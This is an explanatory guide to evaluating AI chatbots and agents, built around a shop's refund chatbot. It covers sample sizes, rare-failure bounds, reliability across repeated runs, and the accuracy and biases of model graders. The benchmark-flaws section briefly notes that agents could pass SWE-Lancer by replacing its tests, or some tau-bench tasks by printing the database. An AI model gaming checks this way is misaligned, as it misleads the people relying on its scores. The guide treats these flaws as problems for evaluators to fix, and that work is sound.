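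Now suppose the shop lines up the answers and finds 14 questions that only the new chatbot passed and four that only the old one passed. The other 182 questions had the same result for both, so they show no difference. The difference is still 5 points, but its margin falls to 4.1, which rules out zero. The gain comes from the fact that both chatbots find many of the same questions easy or hard. In Miller's formula,

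Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two average scores. If the variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired comparison halves the variance. Some of the luck in each trial is unshared, which usually keeps the correlation between real systems well below 1.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing the number of items by *power analysis*, working out in advance how large a test must be to detect a difference that matters. If the two chatbots disagree on 9% of questions, as in this example, the shop would need about 1,750 different questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points. With 200 questions, it can detect only large changes.

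### Failures too rare to appear

A margin around an average is little help in judging a failure that happens once in thousands of conversations, such as revealing one customer's address to another. Suppose the shop runs n independent tests for this and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 200 tests, the limit is about 1.5%. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month could pass such a test and still leak about 150 addresses in that time.

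This calculation also requires independent tests. If leaks depend entirely on the subject of the question, the shop has to divide 3 by its 200 subjects, which gives a limit of 1.5%. Dividing by its 3,000 replies would give 0.1%, which is too low.

IMDA puts the number of prompts a tester needs to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000 for each category of risk. It refers readers to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI. Mohiuddin gives no calculation, and the figure is wrong. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a rate of 0.01% gives:

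| Independent prompts | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 92,100 | 99.99% |

If a system fails on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who runs 10,000 prompts should expect one failure on average, but 37% of such tests would find none. To be 99.99% confident of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 92,000 prompts. Ten thousand would be enough only for failures about nine times as common. Both documents use the 10,000 figure to argue that testing by brute force is impractical, and the correction strengthens that argument. Most testers in the foundation's pilot used only a few hundred test cases.

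Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not precisely how often. One failure in 10,000 independent tests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

For a chatbot that answers single messages, finding 92,000 unrelated questions is much harder than paying for the calls. At the prices in the earlier example, 92,000 replies with grading would cost about $985. For an agent that works for an hour on each task, the cost would matter as well.

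Testers need fewer questions if they focus on situations where failures are likely. Suppose all the failures occur when a customer asks about somebody else's order, and 1% of messages are like this. An overall failure rate of 0.01% then means a rate of 1% among those messages, so about 300 different questions about other people's orders give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But this works only if the testers have guessed correctly where the failures occur, because those 300 questions don't test for leaks that begin some other way.

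### Once, at least once and every time

Two agents with the same 60% success rate can behave very differently. One might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. They would differ in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and in the chance that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k.

| | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
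|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in three | 60% | 94% |
| Three successes in three | 60% | 22% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The measure in the last row comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. It equals 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails. Because an agent that fails everything also scores 1, the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. With the paper's five runs per task, it also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, although its score would approach 0 with more runs.

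For example, an airline's agent might approve the same refund request on three of five identical attempts. A customer who asks once cares about the average, but two customers who get different answers to the same case have grounds for complaint. The shop should report average success as its main score, with success in all three trials beside it.

### Reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier research had found errors. They ran each task five times. They also tried five paraphrases of the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

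Their overall reliability score averages three qualities: consistency, robustness to such changes, and predictability, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but this score rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

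Most agents coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, but several were still sensitive to paraphrasing. Recent models' confidence was closer to their success rate on average, but on GAIA they had become no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong. The chatbot would need to make that distinction if the shop wanted it to pass doubtful cases to staff.

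The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The evidence for the general trend is stronger than for any comparison between two models. If an agent scores 80% on 26 tasks, the margin of error for its score on similar tasks is about 15 points, and running each task five times does little to narrow it. The study also used only one set-up per benchmark. It set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

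Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that reliability will follow as models improve. They accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Consistency is not always desirable, though, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the same qualities and adds two, including recoverability, for systems that act on the world or retain memory. For the shop, recoverability would include whether staff can reverse a mistaken payment.

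### What Princeton asked of NIST

The Princeton University group used an earlier version of this study, with 14 models, in its March comment on NIST's draft guidance for benchmarks. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include the variance for each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. It also asks evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

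Their argument is strongest for systems that act without a person checking the result. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful to an employee who reads its drafts, but a customer-service chatbot's mistakes go straight to the customer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

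Requiring five runs of every question, however, would leave room for fewer questions within a fixed number of replies, which would widen the margin of error on generalized accuracy. IMDA allows testers to repeat only a representative subset. With 3,000 replies, the shop could ask 2,000 different questions once, then choose 100 of them at random and run each ten more times. The single replies would give a margin of error of 1.3 points at a 90% pass rate, and the repeated ones would show how often the chatbot changes its answer.

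## How a model grades an output

The shop's margins of error are meaningful only if the 3,000 grades are correct. The accuracy of the grades depends on the kind of grader, the information it receives and the form of its verdict.

### Kinds of grader

Suppose the shop's store credit lasts 12 months, and the chatbot answers the headphones question like this: "We can't refund your card after 30 days, but we can give you store credit for the full price. The credit lasts 3 months." The offer is right but the expiry date is wrong, so the customer might throw away a credit note that is still valid.

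| Grader | How it checks the reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Code extracts the offer ("credit") and compares it with the answer key | Pass |
| Executable test | Code looks in the order database for a credit note and no card payment | Pass |
| Text similarity | A program counts the words shared with a reference reply | 96% match |
| Small trained classifier | A model trained to detect harmful content labels the reply | Pass |
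| General model with a rubric | A model compares each statement with the refund policy | Fail |
| Person | An employee who knows the policy reads the reply | Fail |

Exact matches and executable tests suit results that code can check. They are inexpensive to run and give the same result every time, but IMDA warns that they can miss content with unusual spelling or wording. The executable test is still worth running here because it would detect an unauthorized card payment.

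The similarity score compares the reply with a 24-word reference that differs only in stating 12 months for the credit. A correct reply in different words could score much lower. BLEU and ROUGE, long-established measures for translations and summaries, count shared words and phrases in more elaborate ways but have the same weakness. Text similarity is more useful when the wording matters, as in a legal notice that the chatbot must quote in full.

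Small classifiers suit a single, fixed quality that testers need to check many times. Moonshot pairs AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful content from the industry group MLCommons, with the classifier LlamaGuard-2-8B. According to IMDA, this classifier had a lower false negative rate than the alternatives considered, so it missed fewer unacceptable replies. That is a sensible priority for a safety test because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see a missed violation. A low miss rate isn't enough, however, because a grader that flagged every reply would also have one. Testers who want to measure how often the system refuses requests need a different grader, and Moonshot lets them substitute a general model with new criteria.

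A model trained specifically for grading can grade less accurately than a general one. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, score replies to harmful requests. Its scores differed from human ones by an average of 35% of the scale, compared with 10% for the general model GPT-4.1. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to Prometheus being built on an older, weaker model.

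A general model with a rubric is suitable for grading open-ended replies when someone can write down what makes a reply acceptable. People still need to settle unclear criteria, judge cases with serious consequences and check a sample of the automatic grades.

### Inside a grading prompt

NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, explains how a model grader works. The tester writes a prompt template with slots for the input and output and, if needed, a reference answer, background documents, the conversation and any tool calls. For each test case, the software fills in the slots, sends the prompt to the grader and extracts a score from its response.

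The shop's template would include the customer's question, the date, the refund policy, the criterion, the chatbot's reply and a record of any payments. The fixed instructions might read: "Compare the reply with the policy. Fail it if it makes an offer the policy doesn't allow, or gets any condition, date or amount wrong. Otherwise pass it. Ignore style and length. Explain your reasoning briefly, then write PASS or FAIL on the last line."

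A language model writes one token at a time, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) for comparing two replies likewise puts a short explanation before the verdict, which goes in square brackets. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the replies, their length and the names of the assistants, but the grader may not follow them.

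The harness then has to find the verdict in the grader's response. NVIDIA's software can read a structured format called JSON or search free text for a pattern such as "SCORE:" followed by a number. The search takes the first match, so if the grader writes "SCORE: 5 would require the correct expiry date" and ends with "SCORE: 2", the harness will record a 5. JSON avoids this problem, but a response that hits the length limit may stop before the JSON is complete. The software then records "NaN" ("not a number") instead of a score.

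Unreadable verdicts can be rare. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tried five scoring formats with three graders and could read at least 99.8% of the verdicts in every combination. At that rate, the shop would lose at most about six of its 3,000 grades. As with timeouts, rerunning the grader on the stored replies is better than counting those replies as wrong or leaving them out. A person can then grade any replies whose verdicts are still unreadable.

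### Why the grader needs the policy

Without the policy, no grader can reliably detect that the chatbot's claim about three months is false. At a second shop where store credit does last three months, the same reply to the same question would be correct. A grader that sees only the question and the reply receives identical text in both cases, so if it gives both replies the same grade, it is wrong about one of them.

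A more capable grader doesn't solve this problem, because reasoning alone can't establish when a particular shop's store credit expires. The grader can only guess from what shops usually do, so it will tend to pass a fluent reply with plausible terms. The criterion doesn't help either if it only requires the chatbot to decline a cash refund and offer store credit, because the false reply does both.

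*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how models' grading changes when they lose the reference they grade against. Two of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Lin then removed parts of the marking guide for 12 of the questions and had the same graders mark the same answers again.

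Lin measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. The correlation was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the detailed criteria barely changed it. Without the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

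The damage depended on whether graders could work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question, they separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its former size. The shop's expiry date is also something graders can't work out without the official answer.

More reasoning effort changed the average score a grader gave by at most 0.6% of full marks when the official answer was available, but it mattered more when the answer was missing. Lin had no human marks for comparison, so the results show how consistent the graders were but not whether an examiner would have agreed with them.

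Lin also had the graders mark a blank answer sheet and a sheet containing the official answers. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99%. The shop could run the same check by having its grader mark 200 blank replies, which should all fail, and 200 replies that staff wrote from the policy, which should nearly all pass.

### MT-Bench and G-Eval

Using general models as graders became common in 2023. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the method as a response to the limits of BLEU and ROUGE, which often fail to capture coherence or factual accuracy. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, in a paper that established the name "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4's judgments agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, which helped the method spread.

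G-Eval, by Liu, Iter and colleagues, appeared the same year. It had GPT-4 score texts by filling in a form, and it used the probability that the model gave to each possible score. If a grader gives a 30% probability to 3, 60% to 4 and 10% to 5, its weighted score is

0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8

An ordinary grader would write 4. The weighted score can separate two replies that would otherwise tie. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a tester can approximate the weighted score by grading the same reply many times at a temperature above zero and averaging the scores.

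### Pass/fail, scales, pairs and checklists

A *pass/fail* verdict is enough to estimate how often the chatbot follows the policy, but it doesn't help much in choosing the best of several acceptable replies. Gondara and colleagues had three models grade 15,406 replies to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt. The top score was tied for 77 to 78% of prompts with pass/fail grades, compared with 40 to 47% with scores from 0 to 100.

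A 0–100 scale is less precise than it looks. The three graders used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and most of the scores were multiples of five. If two random replies have a probability t of receiving the same score, the scale is equivalent to one with 1/t equally used levels. For one grader, t was 0.143, so its scale was equivalent to one with seven levels. Across the three graders, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to seven to ten levels, and a 1–5 scale to about three to four.

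Gondara and colleagues recommend either scale over pass/fail, whereas NVIDIA recommends labelled categories such as "poor", "acceptable" and "good" over numerical scores. NVIDIA argues that one grader's 7 may be another's 5, but offers no measurements. The recommendations serve different purposes, since Gondara and colleagues needed a ranking to select the best replies as training data, while the shop needs to know which replies break its policy. Gondara and colleagues also compared the rankings with GPT-4's scores, not with human scores.

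*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with human scores on three grading scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on each scale. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The differences are small, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale gave the closest agreement.

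Their study more clearly supports keeping the same scale throughout. When models scored the same items on different scales, their scores were very consistent for toxic language (0.95 on average) but less so for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench (0.74). If the shop changed its scale between two tests, it could mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in the chatbot.

In *pairwise choice*, the grader picks the better of two replies. This suits qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as tone, but the winning reply can still break the policy. Irrelevant features also sway pairwise choices more easily than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added such features, choosing ones that graders tend to favour. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but changed only 9% of absolute scores.

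The order of the two replies can also affect the grader's choice. Gondara and colleagues had graders compare each reply with an identical copy, so the only correct verdict was a tie. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 99.6% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and strongly favoured the reply shown first. A tester should therefore run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene coach, avoids the effect by grading each reply in a separate prompt.

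A *checklist* breaks the judgement into separate questions. For the headphones reply, the grader could check the type of offer, the amount and the expiry date. The separate answers show the shop what went wrong, but they don't always make the grades more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a rubric across four benchmarks and five models, and found that one plain rubric in a single prompt was usually best.

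Elaborate grading methods could be much less accurate. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 24% of the scale when a model split the rubric for harmful requests into weighted subcriteria, and to 44% when a model rewrote the rubric in more detail.

Checking items one at a time gave mixed results. On biology questions with up to 22 required points, it cut the error of the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, but the test had only 48 answers, so that difference could easily be due to chance. On a task about ordering DNA, all five models did worse when they checked items separately. The study used no reasoning models, and all five models are now old. The shop could start with one prompt that asks for a verdict on each of the three facts, and split it only if a check against human labels shows that splitting helps.

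### The AI Security Institute's rubrics

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades long scientific plans that have no single correct answer. One task asks for instructions to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Experts write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader works through the levels in order and stops at the first unmet requirement. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work.

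This method stops good detail from making up for a fatal mistake, but it can give very different plans the same score. Two plans might both score 2 because they omit the same step, even though one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. The grader therefore also awards *partial credits*, worth one to four points for each requirement, wherever it appears in the rubric. The shop could use the same pair of scores. A reply promising an unauthorized cash refund would fail however well it explained everything else, and the partial credits would show how much it got right.

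AISI runs the grader ten times on each plan and reports the median score. This reduces the effect of an occasional odd grade but can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. When experts checked a small sample of petunia plans that the grader had scored as workable, they lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The rubric required each plan to name the specific *vector*, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene, but the grader often accepted a generic one. The sample included only plans with passing scores, so it doesn't show how often the grader was too strict.

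Pencharz and colleagues treat such disagreements as a reason to revise the rubric. If the vector's name is essential, the rubric should state that a generic vector fails. Otherwise, the requirement should be removed. A rubric can also be too narrow, in which case the grader will mark down valid methods that the experts didn't list. The grader sometimes credited plans with information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts. AISI published this account in December 2024. Newer graders may make fewer of these mistakes, but they still depend on experts to decide what the rubric requires.

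### When rule-based grading fails

These problems are a reason to grade with code where possible, and Anthropic's developer documentation calls code-based grading "fastest and most reliable". Code applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents and found that seven had flaws in how they judged success. Their examples include several serious faults in code-based checks, one of them in CVE-Bench, which was not among the ten.

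| Benchmark | Fault in the check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | An unchanged database counted as success on impossible requests | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | The tests missed unusual cases | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness was overestimated by about 31 points |
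| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The check looked for a command in a log, not for evidence that it had run | Success was overestimated by 32.5% |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault could easily occur in the shop's test. When a customer asks for a refund outside the policy, the right outcome is often no payment. A test that checks only for payments would therefore pass a chatbot that crashed or returned an empty reply. In τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. Lin's blank answer sheet would have exposed the problem before anyone published a score.

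Text searches have similar weaknesses. A rule that looks for "store credit" would pass both "We don't offer store credit" and a reply that lists every possible outcome. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the whole database. Zhu and colleagues advise testers to check for negations and make sure listing every answer doesn't earn a pass. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

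These examples show that rule-based grading isn't always safer, but they don't show that model graders would have done better on the same tasks. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, a model grader accepted empty replies as correct when the expected answer was "N/A". Faults in code are also repeatable, so a tester who finds one can correct every affected score by fixing the rule and regrading the stored outputs.

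The shop can combine the two methods to grade the refund chatbot. Code can check whether any money moved and whether the credit note has the right value, while a model compares the chatbot's explanation with the policy. In the headphones example, the code would pass the credit note and the model would fail the three-month claim. The shop should count the reply as a failure but keep both verdicts, so that staff know to correct what the chatbot tells customers and not change the payment system.

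## How accurate model graders are

A grader is *consistent* if it gives the same output the same verdict each time, and *valid* if the verdict is right. If the shop's grader checks the reply that promises three months of store credit instead of 12, and passes it in all ten runs, it is consistent but not valid. A tester can measure consistency just by rerunning the grader, but measuring validity also requires human labels, answers that code has checked, or some other reference to compare the verdicts with.

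In a test described in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with no reference answer. At least one rating in five differed from the grader's most frequent score for that response. According to Google's guidance on auditing model graders, which Lagonsin (2026) summarizes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, large swings between runs are a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. If the shop's grader gives different verdicts on the same reply about day 30, the reason may be that the policy doesn't say when the 30 days start.

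### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of validity is the share of outputs on which the grader and people agree. This can be very misleading when most outputs are acceptable. If the shop's staff label 200 replies and accept 190, a grader that passes everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time but misses all ten failures.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

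κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their usual pass rates but gave verdicts without looking at the replies. For the grader that passes everything, pₑ is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

| | Passes everything | Flags 7 of the 10 failures and 3 good replies |
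|---|---|---|
| Agreement with staff | 95% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.68 |

The two graders' raw agreement differs by only two points, although one of them is useless. Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. If the second grader kept the same error rates but only 1% of replies were bad, its kappa would fall from 0.68 to 0.42. A shop that improved its chatbot could see its grader's kappa drop even though the grader was no worse at recognizing bad replies. Testers should therefore be careful when comparing kappas from different sets of outputs.

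### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026. Each grader compared pairs of replies from three benchmarks. The graders made about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs, all at a temperature of zero.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What decides the right verdict | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
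| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts' preferences | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which reply the benchmark marks as better | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench (0.51) and RewardBench (0.90), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on JudgeBench (0.88). Other graders' ranks varied widely across benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B coming fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because MT-Bench scores are so close together that tiny differences change the ranking. The benchmarks also test different skills, so a grader that agrees with people about which chat reply is better may still be unable to find the error in a proof.

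Norman and colleagues also reran 17 of the graders three to five times on the same pairs. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader, scoring 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time, even though each reply appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose the reply in one position about 63% of the time. Rerunning a grader can't reveal this position bias, because a grader that always picked the first reply would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues recommend that testers report kappa, swap the order of replies, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two kinds of benchmark.

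The study used one prompt and only English text. It also turned off or limited reasoning in several models, so graders that reason before giving a verdict may do better.

### How much of the kappa gap comes from ties

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the agreement and kappa figures seem to cover different sets of comparisons.

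Raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues describe three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and put chance agreement at about one third, so kappa appears to include ties. If kappa also left them out, chance agreement with two balanced labels would be one half, and Gemini's kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.70.

With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini matched people on this share of all the pairs:

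1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 = 0.67

Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance lowers it from 0.67 to 0.51. Each step accounts for about half of the total drop. The graders seem bad at recognizing ties. For example, if people called a quarter of the pairs ties, Gemini would have matched only about 15% of those.

The gap was smaller on the other benchmarks, averaging 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the grader's error rate. On RewardBench, the graders were wrong about 9% of the time on average, close to the 10-point gap, so the gap is smaller there mostly because the graders make fewer mistakes.

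MT-Bench also has a ceiling. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the benchmark's original results, in which people agreed with one another on 81 to 82% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with people on 80 to 85%. The 2026 graders scored 79 to 85%. They may well be better than GPT-4 was, but MT-Bench can't show it because people disagree with one another on nearly a fifth of the comparisons.

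### The order of the replies

A grader that compares two replies reads them in sequence, usually labelled A and B, and both the position and the label can influence its choice. This probably matters most when the replies are close in quality, as in Gondara and colleagues' test with identical copies.

Testers measure how much the order of two replies affects a grader by swapping them and counting how often the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which this *flip rate* ranged from 25 to 50%. In their own study, the flip rate averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

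A grader can have a high flip rate without favouring either position overall. MiniMax M2.7 chose each position almost equally often on MT-Bench, but swapping the replies changed 18% of its verdicts. Some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, because its verdicts also varied more than most graders' did when the order stayed the same. A tester who reported only the average preference for a position would miss these changes.

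The shop's pass/fail grader avoids this bias, but a grader choosing between two chatbots' answers would not.

### Length

Fuller answers are often better, so a model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality and reward padding. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect inside the grader. They made versions of answers that differed only in surface features, such as extra phrases, an academic citation or a note that most reviewers had liked the answer, and recorded the internal activity of three open models while they graded them.

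The surface changes shifted the graders' internal activity in a few consistent directions. Adding such a shift artificially made the graders score unaltered answers as if they contained the surface feature. Subtracting it brought biased scores back towards their original level. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the biases have a stable cause inside the model, at least in models of this size.

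It is less clear whether length still matters much in practice. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20 to 40% of the variance in verdicts, but they themselves found practically no correlation (below 0.011) between the verdict and the difference in length for any of 21 graders. Google warned in October 2026 that graders reward longer and more confident answers even when these are inaccurate. According to Lagonsin, Google based the warning on published research, so it isn't a new measurement that contradicts Norman and colleagues' finding.

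Norman and colleagues report a surprisingly low correlation with length. If people tend to prefer fuller answers, even an unbiased grader that usually agrees with people should show some correlation. A correlation across ordinary pairs also can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

A better test of length bias keeps the content fixed and adds padding. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a harmless stock passage to replies from LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead graders. Their measure of the bias was 0.547 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. Length bias has probably fallen a good deal since 2023, but it hasn't disappeared on hard cases. The shop can check its own grader by adding a friendly but empty paragraph to 100 replies that staff failed, then counting how many the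 grader now passes.

### A grader's own answers

Graders may also favour answers from the same model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a language model tends to assign high probability to its own writing. If the grader gives higher scores to more probable text, its own answers gain an advantage even when nothing identifies their source.

Early studies often counted how many times a model grader chose its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model's answers may actually be better than a much weaker model's every time. Testers therefore have to separate a grader's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers.

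Yang, Hu and colleagues did this by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, in both orders. The measure of bias is

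β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ₀, is how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed almost no difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

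A score near zero can also come from an inconsistent grader. Llama-3.2-3B had no measurable bias, but it chose the same answer in both orders so rarely that both of its rates were below 1%. The method relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.66, so some apparent favouritism may reflect a real difference that they didn't detect. When three experts grouped a set of deliberately close answers by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones for 80% of pairs.

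*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using criteria that code can check. In one experiment, 12 graders judged whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to call it a pass if the program was its own as if it was an unrelated model's. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few such mistakes with other models' code.

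The main reason may be repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem when writing the code, it may misunderstand it again when grading. That would harm the shop just as much, because a chatbot and a grader built on the same model could both be wrong about when the 30 days start.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, marked down its own answers in the chat comparisons but was 1.8 times as likely to overrate failed code when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Whether a model is biased towards itself therefore depends on the task, and also on how bias is measured. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each grader's ranking of its own answer with the rankings that outside graders gave the same answer. By that measure, every grader favoured itself. Showing the graders which model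 had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

Self-preference can be large enough to change a leaderboard. Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed criteria. They had no objective answers to compare against, so they used the majority verdict of five graders as the reference.

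### Languages other than English

Models may grade answers less accurately in languages for which they had much less training text. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 graded less reliably outside English, and describes a way to test any grader without human labels. The software damages a good answer, for example by removing sentences or changing numbers, and checks whether the grader prefers the original.

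KC tried this with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Language | Preferred the original | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred a padded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

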